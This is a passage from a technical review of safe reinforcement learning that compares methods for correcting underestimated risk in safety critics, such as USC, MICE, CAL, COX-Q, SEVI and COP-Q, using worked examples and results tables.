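3. It averages the costs of these neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.
4. It moves the critic's estimate towards this average, with a penalty for moving too far at once.

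If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0.2 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the new target is 0.4. The step relies on similar actions having similar costs. Near a sharp boundary, such as the edge of a cliff, an action with an uncertain estimate could be deadly even though all its neighbours with confident estimates are safe. The refinement would then train the critic to underestimate that action's cost.

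### Is the Uncertain Safety Critic safer?

In CarGoal2, USC estimated the slope of the cost much more accurately than the other two critics. Its error was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for CSC. This supports the objection to CSC, whose conservative training more than tripled the ordinary critic's slope error. However, CSC was the best of the three at separating hazardous areas from safe ones on average, with a contrast error of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for USC and 0.09 for the ordinary critic.

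A more accurate slope should lead to a better policy, but the advantage in cost during training is smaller and less consistent. The table gives the average cost per episode over five runs. All the methods used DDPG as the underlying learning algorithm. In the CarButton tasks, the car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. FetchReach is a robot-arm task, and HalfCheetah is a running task with a speed limit.

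| Task | Cost budget | Ordinary critic | CSC | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

CSC had a clearly higher cost than the ordinary critic on three of the six tasks, and a lower cost on only two. Training a critic to overestimate danger therefore doesn't reliably make the agent safer. The penalty may also distort the estimates more in this version of CSC than in the original, because DDPG learns from a large replay buffer, whose data can differ a lot from what the current policy would produce.

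USC had a lower cost than CSC on five tasks, but not in CarButton1, and it was over budget on four. The paper's main claim, that USC reduces safety violations by about 40%, is based on a comparison with plain DDPG, which has no safety mechanism and had a cost of 9.50 in CarButton1. USC earned more reward than CSC on four of the tasks, including both CarButton tasks, but it took longer to train, for example 20 hours instead of 10 in CarGoal2.

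After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten more times. The table shows the results for CarButton2:

| Method | Average cost | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety mechanism | 31.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary critic | 0 | 0% |
| CSC | 14.1 | 80% |
| USC without refinement | 24.0 | 100% |
| USC | 13.6 | 100% |

In CarButton2, the agent with the ordinary critic had a perfect safety record but never pressed the button. It was more cautious than the agent whose critic was trained to be conservative, so a conservative critic doesn't always produce a more cautious agent. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that other safe-learning methods also often kept their costs low by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task.

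USC completed two more runs out of ten than CSC, at almost the same cost. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. The refinement step seems to matter more, since the average cost was much higher without it, but costs varied so widely between runs that this comparison is also uncertain.

According to the published figures, every method far exceeded the budget of 5 in CarGoal2 after training. USC had the lowest average cost, 20.3, followed by CPO with 21.5, and CSC had 27.0. The comparison with the budget may be misleading, because the published averages for all four car tasks look like counts of hazard contacts, and the task description sets a cost of only 0.2 per contact. Each average is a multiple of 0.1, as the average of ten whole numbers must be, whereas averages of ten costs in steps of 0.2 would usually need a second decimal place. If the figures are counts, only USC and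 CPO were within budget in CarGoal2, with true costs of about 4.1 and 4.3, and CSC was over budget at 5.4.

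## Can the bias be measured and corrected while the agent learns?

A conservative critic raises its estimates of risk whether or not they were too low. Other methods are meant to remove the bias at its source, or to measure it during training and correct the estimates by that amount. The earliest of these methods were for estimates of reward, where the bias has the opposite sign.

### Separating selection from evaluation

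The lowest of several noisy estimates is too low because the same number both selects the action and supplies its value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates these two steps for rewards. The learner keeps two tables of values, A and B. To update A, it finds the next action with the highest value in A, but uses B's value for that action in the target. To update B, it swaps the tables. Because the tables are trained on different experience, an action that looks best in A by luck is no more likely than any other to be overrated in B.

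Van Hasselt tried this on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about five cents on average, or walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a common learning-rate schedule, ordinary Q-learning estimated that every bet was worth more than $22. Double Q-learning's estimates approached the true values much faster.

For risk, the learner would pick the action with the lowest estimate in A and use B's estimate for that action. In the earlier example, ten actions each had a true risk of 0.10 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the lowest estimate averaged 0.023. If B's estimates were independent of A's, B's estimate for the chosen action would average exactly 0.10.

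A small bias remains when the actions differ. Suppose two actions have risks of 0.05 and 0.15, and noise makes A select the riskier one 20% of the time. B's estimate then averages 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, which is above the lower risk of 0.05. This error makes a safety critic more cautious. For rewards, the error is an underestimate, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) raises the concern that it could leave the learner stuck with a poor policy.

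Independent estimates are hard to get from neural networks. Double DQN (van Hasselt et al., 2015) takes its second set of estimates from a delayed copy of the network, which repeats many of the original's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Nagarajan, White and Machado instead trained two Q-functions on different batches of data. This reduced overestimation further, and their agent outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

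### The lower estimate for reward, the higher one for risk

Fujimoto and colleagues found that a delayed copy helps little when a separate policy network learns from the critic, because the policy changes so slowly that the copy and the original stay almost the same. Two separately trained critics worked better but still overestimated reward, because they shared a replay buffer and learned from each other's estimates. Their algorithm, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two estimates in every target. This can underestimate reward, but such errors seldom spread, and the same is true of overestimates of risk.

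For risk, the equivalent rule therefore takes the higher estimate. The table applies both rules to the ten actions with a true risk of 0.10, assuming that the critics' errors are independent:

| Estimate used | Average for one given action | Average of the lowest among ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics | 0.072 | 0.007 |
| Single critic | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| Higher of two critics | 0.128 | 0.066 |

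Taking the higher of two critics' estimates overstates the risk of any one action, but an agent that picks the lowest-valued of ten actions still underestimates that action's risk by a third. Using the highest of four estimates would almost cancel this error. With 100 actions, it would take about seven critics, so no fixed number is right for every task. Real critics also share some of their errors, and taking the highest estimate does not correct an error that all of them make.

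Some designers apply TD3's rule to costs without reversing it. *Max-Min Throughput in RSMA-Aided SWIPT for Sustainable Internet of Underground Things* (2026), which trains an agent to manage a wireless network, uses the lower of two cost estimates in both the training targets and the policy updates. By the argument above, this makes underestimation worse. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains four cost critics and filters actions by their highest estimate, so that one low estimate can't get an action accepted. The paper describes this as a heuristic.

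### How far off are cost critics in practice?

Researchers measure the bias by comparing a critic's estimates with the costs the agent later incurs. Gao and colleagues did this for CPO and for PID-Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the weight on cost with a type of feedback controller used in industry. They averaged the discounted cost of the current policy over 1,000 episodes and subtracted it from the critic's estimate. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in several environments.

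In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found severe underestimation in a version of soft actor-critic with an adjustable cost weight. They used 100 episodes for each comparison. Their agent learned from a replay buffer, while CPO and PID-Lagrangian use fresh data from the current policy. So the problem isn't limited to agents that learn from old data.

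These measurements show that the bias exists but not what causes it. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the search for low-cost actions. But a critic whose estimates start near zero and rise slowly would underestimate cost early in training even without that search.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a small error can make these methods adjust the weight on cost in the wrong direction, because they raise it when the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it when the estimate is below. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic estimates 23. The algorithm then lowers the weight when it should raise it, and the policy becomes less cautious.

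### How MICE works

The method of Gao and colleagues is called Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation, or MICE. It adds an extra cost near remembered dangers and adjusts the size of that cost according to the measured bias. Each round of training goes through these steps:

1. The agent collects data with its current policy and stores the states in which it incurred a cost.
2. It multiplies each state, which is a list of numbers, by a random matrix. The resulting list is shorter, but distances between states stay roughly the same, so searching the memory takes less computation.
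3. For each state it visits, it finds the ten nearest states in the memory and gives each a similarity of 0.001/(distance² + 0.001).
4. It adds up the similarities and takes the square root. The result, after normalisation, is the intrinsic cost, c_I.
5. It trains the critic towards c + β · c_I + γ · (estimated cost from the next state), where c is the ordinary cost.
6. It compares the critic's estimates with the costs along sampled trajectories and adjusts β.

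Before normalisation, a state identical to ten stored ones has an intrinsic cost of about 3.2. The cost falls to 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and to 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The extra cost is therefore concentrated around states where the agent has already been in trouble.

The rule for β is

new β = max{γⁿ · (β − α · e/c_I), 0}

where e is the estimate minus the true value, α is the learning rate and n is the number of updates so far. Take β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and c_I = 0.5. If the critic underestimates cost by 1, the expression in brackets rises to 0.7, and if it overestimates cost by 1, the expression falls to 0.3. The factor γⁿ then shrinks the result.

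The memory holds unsafe states from the previous round's policy, so that they stay relevant to the current policy. Gao and colleagues say it also protects against forgetting. These two aims conflict somewhat. If the memory kept only the latest round's unsafe states, a round without violations would leave it empty, and the extra cost would disappear just when the agent had learned to avoid the danger.

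### What do the theorems about MICE establish?

Gao and colleagues prove that the cost estimate converges to the optimal value with probability 1. Like van Hasselt's proof for double Q-learning, theirs assumes a finite problem, a lookup table and infinitely many visits to every state and action. The experiments used neural networks and continuous states, so the proof does not cover them. The condition on visits is also awkward for a safety method, because it requires the agent to take every dangerous action infinitely many times.

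The estimate converges because the correction fades. At γ = 0.99, the factor γⁿ is 0.37 at the 100th update and below 0.01 at the 500th. Each update multiplies β by such a factor again, so β shrinks even faster. If the critic still underestimates cost after 500 updates, the formula can hardly raise β in response. The theorem implies that the extra cost doesn't permanently distort a table of values, but it doesn't establish how much underestimation the method removes early on.

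The theorem and the implementation also define the true value differently. The formula for β uses the optimal value, which is unknown, so the implementation substitutes the discounted cost along trajectories from the current policy. This is the right comparison for a critic meant to describe the current policy. But an agent that maximises reward within a budget doesn't generally minimise cost, so the current policy's cost can stay well above the optimal value in the theorem.

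A second theorem limits the expected cost after each policy update:

expected discounted cost ≤ d − I + √(2φ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here d is the cost limit and I is the expected discounted total of the extra costs β · c_I. The last term is the same as in CSC's bound, with φ in place of δ. It again comes to about 1,400 · ε_C with the experiments' settings.

With d = 25 and ε_C = 0.01, the last term adds 14 to the limit, so the extra costs must total at least 14 to bring the bound back to 25. With ε_C = 0.1, they must total 140. Without them, the bound would be 165, which is uninformative if no step costs more than 1, because the discounted total then can't exceed 100. As β decays, I goes to zero and the bound becomes the one for CPO. The proof also uses the old policy's exact costs, so it treats the extra cost as a safety margin and doesn't cover errors in the critic.

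### Did MICE reduce violations?

The main experiments covered eight simulated tasks. In four of them, a point-shaped robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or circle inside a boundary. In the other four, a robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. Each method trained for ten million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

MICE had far fewer violations than the competing methods and earned similar or more reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. It also matched the safety of Saute and Simmer, two competing methods designed to prevent all violations, in these tasks and earned more reward than they did. MICE's cost estimates were clearly higher than those of the other methods, and the error in its estimates approached zero.

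Gao and colleagues also tested using the higher of two cost critics' estimates on two of the navigation tasks. This reduced but did not eliminate the underestimation, and MICE was more accurate and safer. They attribute the remaining bias to the two networks being similar. The table above suggests that some bias would remain even if the networks were independent, because the agent would still search for the lowest estimate.

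The fixed-constant version of MICE from the previous section used constants of 3, 5 and 15. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger penalty isn't always safer. This is possibly because a large constant makes every policy appear to exceed the limit, so the algorithm can no longer detect when it has met it. Chance differences between runs might also explain part of the gap between 3 and 5.

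### When the bias changes sign

MICE can reduce its extra cost to zero but not below, so it cannot lower an estimate that is too high for other reasons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (2024) that a correction must be able to raise or lower the estimate. They trained a simulated hopping robot with the weight on cost fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and measured the error when the algorithm used the lower, the average or the higher of two cost estimates. The critic overestimated or underestimated cost depending on the weight. Since the weight keeps changing during normal training, none of these three rules was right throughout.

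Adaptive Ensemble C-learning trains N cost critics and changes how it combines their estimates by adjusting an integer, K. If K is positive, the algorithm drops the K lowest estimates and averages the rest. If K is negative, it drops that many of the highest instead. For example, if ten critics estimate a cost at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the plain average is 5.5, K = 3 gives 7, and K = −3 gives 4.

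To set K, the agent runs a test trajectory with its current policy and compares the critics' average estimate with the discounted cost that follows each step. A feedback controller then changes K. Under the printed formula, an overestimate raises K if the controller's settings are positive, which would make the overestimate worse, so the settings presumably have to be negative.

Zhang and colleagues prove that raising K always raises the expected estimate, and that with enough critics the smallest K gives an underestimate on average and the largest an overestimate. Some K in between should therefore nearly remove the bias. The theorem assumes that all actions have the same true cost and that the critics' errors are random and evenly spread. One of its printed limits is larger than the largest error these assumptions allow, but changing a sign corrects it, and the conclusion still holds.

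A single K applies to all states. If the critics overestimate cost by 5 in half of the states and underestimate it by 5 in the other half, the average error is zero and K doesn't change. An action filter that used these estimates would still miss unsafe actions in the states where cost is underestimated. MICE is better suited to local errors because its extra cost depends on the state.

The second part of the method deals with an error that would exist even with a perfect critic. A cost limit applies to a whole episode, but many algorithms check it against the average estimate over the replay buffer, which mostly contains states from the middle of episodes. If an episode has an expected cost of 20, spread evenly, the expected remaining cost averages about 10. An algorithm with a limit of 15 would wrongly accept the policy as safe. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate buffer of starting states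 and check the limit against the average estimate over those states. Without this buffer, one simulated robot was far too cautious and another greatly exceeded its limit.

Tests on nine tasks, with five seeds each, compared two versions of the method with five algorithms that use only fresh data. The version based on soft actor-critic kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks, while the other slightly exceeded it on four. In a task where a four-legged robot runs in circles, the soft actor-critic version earned a reward of 3,636, compared with 763 for the best of the five algorithms. Much of the gain in reward may come from reusing old data. Replacing the adaptive rule with a plain average of all the critics, which isolates the effect of the correction, made learning less stable on the two tasks tested.

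Wang, Lin and Zhang, in *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, had earlier used measured error to adjust a group of reward critics.

### Correcting without measuring

Running extra episodes to measure the bias takes time, and the agent can have accidents during them. CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, corrects for the bias without these episodes. It trains several cost critics and estimates cost as their average plus k times their standard deviation, so the correction is largest where the critics disagree. With k = 0, the agent committed significantly more violations, and on two navigation tasks it never settled on a policy within the limit. Setting k too high limited the reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of high estimate for agents that learn from recorded data.

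CAL also penalises the squared distance from the cost limit, which keeps the policy from oscillating across it. As the policy settles, the agent collects more data about the situations it meets, the critics' estimates converge, and the correction shrinks automatically. In tests on a running task, the estimates started too high and gradually approached the measured cost.

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where an agent bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return. In the fourth week, the agent missed 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% for the next best method, and advertisers paid more than twice as much in total. The result shows that the correction can help outside simulation, although missing a target return is a much milder failure than a crash.

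COX-Q, a more recent method from Li and colleagues, uses critics that each predict a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. The algorithm pools these predictions and drops the lowest ones before it computes the training target. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, dropping the two lowest raises the average from 2 to 3.3. In running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q soon had almost no cost in tests.

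Dropping predictions could slow learning in navigation tasks, where costs are rare, so Li and colleagues kept all of them and trained the policy on a cautious estimate of the worst outcomes. Their critic's error converged to zero, while the other methods were too cautious or unstable.

COX-Q was also trained to drive in simulated traffic. In 2,000 test runs at an intersection, it had 12 collisions and CAL had 23. During training, however, COX-Q had 1,123 collisions and departures from the road, compared with 739 for CAL. Each method was trained only once per scenario, and COX-Q also explores differently from CAL, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the bias correction by itself.

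### Rare failures

All of these corrections are weakest at the start of training. In the navigation tasks, COX-Q underestimated cost early in training and exceeded its limit during the same period. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare, and that exploration matters less. CAL's estimates are meant to be too high, but in a navigation task with rare costs they weren't at first. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from so few costs. If all the critics have been trained only on safe outcomes, their estimates can all be near zero, and a correction based on the differences between them is then small.

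Measured feedback is also unreliable when failures are rare. If the true risk is 1%, 100 episodes have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Even 1,000 episodes will typically contain 4 to 16 failures, which gives a measured risk between 0.4% and 1.6%. That is precise enough to detect a critic that predicts no risk, but not one whose risk estimate is off by a quarter.

With a single test trajectory, the feedback is much noisier. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the critic estimates it at 0.5%. On average, 99 trajectories in 100 end safely, which makes the estimate look too high, and one ends in failure, which makes it look far too low. The error averaged over many trajectories is correct, but a controller that reacts to each trajectory will usually weaken the correction when it should strengthen it.

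Li and colleagues suggest replaying informative experiences more often so that the agent learns more from the few failures available, but this can't help before the first failure. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe states would do too much harm, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the agent's replay memory with existing data, reweighted to account for how they differ from the agent's own experience.

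## Does it help if the critic knows how uncertain it is?

A safety critic can output a measure of how uncertain its risk estimate is, along with the estimate itself. The filter can then block an action when the uncertainty is too high, even if the predicted risk is low. On a real robot arm, a filter with this extra check had fewer than half as many unsafe events as one that checked risk alone. But the check helps only if the uncertainty is high for the actions the critic gets wrong, and often it isn't.

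### Chance and lack of data

Suppose a critic puts the risk of falling while crossing the lava bridge at 0.19. The standard error is about 0.01 if the estimate comes from 1,000 crossings, and about 0.12 if it comes from ten. This uncertainty about the estimate is called epistemic, and more data reduces it. Uncertainty about whether the next crossing will end in a fall is called aleatoric. It comes from chance in the environment, so it remains even with perfect data.

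Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the squared error of a prediction is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. No method can work out the two parts from one error at one point without further assumptions, such as that the true function is smooth.

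A filter should treat uncertainty from chance differently from uncertainty from lack of data. The risk value already accounts for chance, since an action that fails 19% of the time has a risk of 0.19. It doesn't account for lack of data, so the filter treats an estimate of 0.02 the same way whether it rests on ten thousand examples or none.

### What each type of critic measures

A distributional critic predicts the range of total costs that could follow an action, usually as a list of quantiles. Suppose a delivery route has a cost of 0 on 90% of trips and 20 on the other 10%. The average cost is 2, so a filter that limits the average to 5 allows the route. The average over the worst fifth of trips, called the conditional value at risk, is 10, so a filter that applies the same limit to this average blocks the route. If failure ends the episode and there is no discounting, the total cost is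 always 0 or 1. A distributional critic then adds no information, because the risk value, which is the probability of failure, determines the whole distribution.

Distributional critics measure randomness in outcomes. Designers commonly measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data with an ensemble, which is a group of critics trained from different starting weights. The critics should agree where data is plentiful and disagree elsewhere. Dropout is a version that needs less compute. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. An evidential critic runs once and outputs a distribution over possible predictions, which is wide if the network has little evidence.

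Some methods measure both kinds of uncertainty. McCarthy and colleagues train several cost critics that each predict quantiles. The spread of the quantiles reflects chance, and the disagreement between critics reflects lack of data. Li and colleagues do the same in COX-Q.

Driving tests of COX-Q give some evidence that predicting quantiles of cost helps. In 2,000 test runs of an overtaking scenario, COX-Q had 99 collisions, a variant of it that used McCarthy and colleagues' exploration rule had 97, and CAL, which predicts only average costs, had 186. At a T-junction, COX-Q had 21 collisions, the variant 28 and CAL 36. However, the variant ran out of time in 887 of the overtaking runs, while COX-Q never did. Each method was trained only once per scenario, so part of the difference could be luck.

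Evidence from another quantile method is weaker. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among obstacles, with a penalty on the worst violation costs. Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals instead of 239, but its average violation cost stayed at 0.05. The penalty, as printed in the paper, depends only on recorded costs, so minimising it can't change the network's predictions. The results were also identical at both risk levels tested, so something other than the penalty may explain the extra goals.

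Qi and colleagues use a distributional critic for reward but consider one unsuitable for cost because the cost limit is a fixed number. This isn't a strong objection, since an episode's cost can vary even when the limit is fixed.

### What a filter can do with the uncertainty

The simplest option is to add a multiple of the disagreement to the estimated risk, as CAL does with cost. The filter can also set a separate limit on uncertainty, as SEVI does.

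*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts it as a failure when the agent enters a region where its models are too uncertain. It trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state. To remove the effect of chance, it draws one random outcome and measures how uncertain the models still are about it. If the uncertainty is too high, the agent has left the region where its models are reliable.

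This approach gives earlier warning than a separate limit on uncertainty. Suppose a corridor is familiar but leads, three steps later, to a room the robot has never seen. The limit allows the robot's next step because that step is familiar. If entering the room counts as a failure, the risk backup passes the risk to earlier steps, and at γ = 0.9 the next step has a risk value of 0.73.

### How SEVI works

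Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, apply an evidential critic to robots that learn on real hardware. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the action's risk and its own epistemic uncertainty.
3. If either number reaches its threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead.
4. The robot carries out the action, and the task policy learns from the result.

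The critic learns from the same risk backup as SQRL, with γ = 0.99. It first converts each training target, y, to log-odds, log(y/(1 − y)), after limiting y to between 0.01 and 0.99. It then treats the converted target as a draw from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers:

- m is its best guess of the mean.
- ν measures the strength of the evidence for m, as if the network had seen ν examples.
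- α and β describe the variance.

The filter uses two quantities computed from them:

estimated risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

epistemic uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

For example, with α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 if ν = 1 and 0.05 if ν = 10. The training loss rewards a good fit and penalises a high ν or α when the prediction is far from its target. SEVI trains two such critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainties.

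Working in log-odds can make the critic underestimate risk. On the last step of the lava bridge, the target is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. After clipping, these targets become log-odds of 4.6 and −4.6, which average −3.7 across all cases. That converts back to a risk of 0.025, a quarter of the true 0.10. The loss gives unusual targets less weight than a plain average does, so the estimate could be even lower. The estimated risk is therefore not a probability of failure when the outcome depends heavily on chance.

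Shithil and Liu use 50 successful and 50 failed runs to choose both thresholds before training, which can partly make up for this distortion. Their risk thresholds for the three tasks are 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65, far above SQRL's default of 0.1. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task, but Shithil and Liu don't report the effect on unsafe events.

The recovery policy learns from recordings of a person steering the robot away from near-failures, with 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for the real one. Its reward is the negative of the estimated risk, and its training also keeps its actions close to the person's. Because the reward doesn't include uncertainty and the filter doesn't check the recovery policy's actions, the policy could take the robot into unfamiliar states, although imitating the person makes this less likely.

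### Did the uncertainty check prevent accidents?

The first simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The second was to carry a square nut to a peg. The real robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without touching forbidden parts of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions.

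The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the final policy's success rate in brackets. All three filters used the same recovery policy.

| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (SERL) | 270 (0.67) | 450 (0.52) | 56 (0.71) |
| Point-estimate critic, as in SQRL | 220 (0.75) | 358 (0.61) | 35 (0.68) |
| SEVI, risk check only | 234 (0.77) | 360 (0.63) | 32 (0.66) |
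| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 154 (0.81) | 310 (0.67) | 15 (0.83) |

The evidential critic's risk estimates were no better than the ordinary critic's, so the improvement came from the uncertainty check. Across the three tasks, the full filter, which checked both risk and uncertainty, had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than one that checked only risk and 31.1% fewer than one that checked only uncertainty.

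Some of the advantage could come from blocking more actions, because a filter with two limits blocks everything the risk limit alone would block. Testing this would require lowering the risk-only filter's threshold until both filters intervened equally often. But extra caution often lowers the success rate, and here success rose from 0.66 to 0.83 on the USB task.

Even with SEVI, the arm had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

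### Detection in unfamiliar conditions

Shithil and Liu also tested the critics on recorded trajectories from altered scenes. They added distracting objects and rearranged the cables in the USB task, and moved the nut and the peg in the nut task. The table shows how many unsafe trajectories each critic detected and how many safe ones it allowed.

| Critic | USB: unsafe detected | USB: safe allowed | Nut: unsafe detected | Nut: safe allowed |
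|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 51% | 65% | 38% | 59% |
| Dropout | 40% | 77% | 55% | 54% |
| Ensemble of five | 43% | 85% | 34% | 85% |
| SEVI, risk only | 54% | 64% | 38% | 54% |
| SEVI | 57% | 91% | 48% | 83% |

SEVI had the best overall balance, but it still missed 43% of the unsafe USB trajectories and 52% of the unsafe nut trajectories, compared with 18% and 34% in familiar scenes. On the USB task, it reduced false alarms much more than missed dangers relative to the point-estimate critic.

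The uncertainty check can't explain the drop in false alarms. A second reason to block an action can only add false alarms, so the two versions of SEVI in this test must also have had different risk estimates or thresholds.

The altered USB scenes were easy to recognise as unfamiliar. On a standard measure of distance from the training data, computed inside the critic's network, they scored above 8.5, while ordinary scenes averaged about 1.2. Yet SEVI allowed 91% of the safe trajectories in the altered scenes, so its uncertainty usually stayed below the threshold. As a result, the robot did not stop every time someone moved a cable, but the filter depended mostly on the critic's risk estimates in scenes for which the critic had no training data.

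SEVI was also faster than the ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot compared with 8.2. But the robot chose an action only every 100 milliseconds, so either would have been fast enough.

### Does an evidential critic measure evidence?

SEVI takes its loss from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which proposed a method for networks that predict a number to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. Meinert and colleagues showed that this loss doesn't determine the uncertainty. The fit to the data depends on β and ν only through the width of the predicted distribution, whose square is

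β(1 + ν)/(να)

Many combinations of β and ν give the same width, and so fit the data equally well. With α = 3 and a squared width of 2/3, for example:

| ν | β | Epistemic uncertainty | SEVI's USB filter (limit 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.91 | blocks |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | blocks |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | allows |

The choice between them depends on the penalty on ν, which always pushes ν down. If training minimised the loss completely, ν would go to zero everywhere, whatever the data.

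In practice, training stops long before that. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on noisy points from a curve and found that ν fell fastest where the early errors were largest. The "epistemic" uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. It was high outside the range of the training data, as it should be, but they conclude that only relative differences in it are meaningful. Noise also affects it, so an action with a random outcome can look unfamiliar even when the critic has plenty of data on it.

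SEVI needs only relative differences in uncertainty, because its thresholds come from test runs. Shithil and Liu also checked that the uncertainty responds to data. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures in which the connector got stuck between two ports, then tested them on 50 more such failures. The uncertainty fell consistently with more training data. This supports using it to compare familiar situations with less familiar ones, but the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of danger because all the test failures resembled the training failures.

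Research on evidential classifiers, which predict categories instead of numbers, has reached similar conclusions. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that these methods can do well on practical tasks even though they measure uncertainty poorly. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) finds that the standard version mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty and is systematically overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. Its remedy is to estimate separately how common each input is in the training data. *Deep Evidential Regression* disputes that its own method mixes up the two kinds, and reports that the method's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data.

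### When errors in reward and risk go together

An agent's reward estimates are uncertain too, and their errors are often linked to errors in its risk estimates. A network that overestimates how fast a robot will run may also overestimate how often it will fall. *COP-Q* uses this link to be cautious about safety without being too pessimistic about reward.

Suppose two networks each predict the reward and the cost of the same action, and the agent maximises reward minus cost:

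| Network | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A cautious agent can take the worse estimate of each quantity, which gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 4. The total is then 2, lower than either network predicts, so the agent may reject a good action. The agent can instead use the network with the lower total, which is network B. But B also has the lower cost estimate, so this rule, though meant to be cautious, uses the more optimistic estimate of safety.

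COP-Q, short for Cholesky-Ordered Projection Q-learning, deals with cost first and then adjusts the reward to match. Let s_C and s_R be the standard deviations of the networks' cost and reward estimates, ρ the correlation between them, and λ the weight on cost. With the setting used for the walking robots, the estimates are

cost = average cost + k_C · s_C

reward = average reward + k_C · ρ · s_R − k_R · √(1 − ρ²) · s_R

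where k_C = λ/√(1 + λ²) and k_R = 1/√(1 + λ²). The name comes from the Cholesky factorisation, a standard way of splitting a table of covariances into ordered steps like these.

In the example, the averages are 3 for cost and 8 for reward, s_C is 1, s_R is 2 and λ is 1. The cost estimate is 3.71. The correlation is exactly 1, so a high cost goes with a high reward, and the reward estimate is 9.41. Any two networks that differ on both quantities are perfectly correlated, because two points always lie on a line, so COP-Q needs at least three networks. If three networks had the same averages and spreads but a correlation of 0.5, the reward estimate would be 7.48. With no correlation it would be 6.59. The cost estimate would be 3.71 in both cases.

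The safety margin on cost shrinks as λ falls, and at λ = 0.1 it is only a tenth of a standard deviation. In tasks with a cost budget, the algorithm lowers λ when the estimated cost is under the limit. A critic that underestimates cost therefore also removes most of the margin meant to protect against that error. *COP-Q* adds the squared penalty from CAL in these tasks to counter the underestimation.

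In the main safety test, four simulated robots had to move forward without falling. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes:

| Method | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse estimate of each, separate networks | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Worse estimate of each, shared networks | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Network with the lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
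| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

COP-Q made little difference for the four-legged robot and a large difference for the humanoid. A humanoid that falls in more than 90% of episodes has not really learned to walk, so this result reflects faster learning as much as caution. The method should help most where reward and safety estimates are most strongly correlated, and that correlation was strongest for the humanoid, at −0.41, compared with −0.05 to −0.13 for the others.

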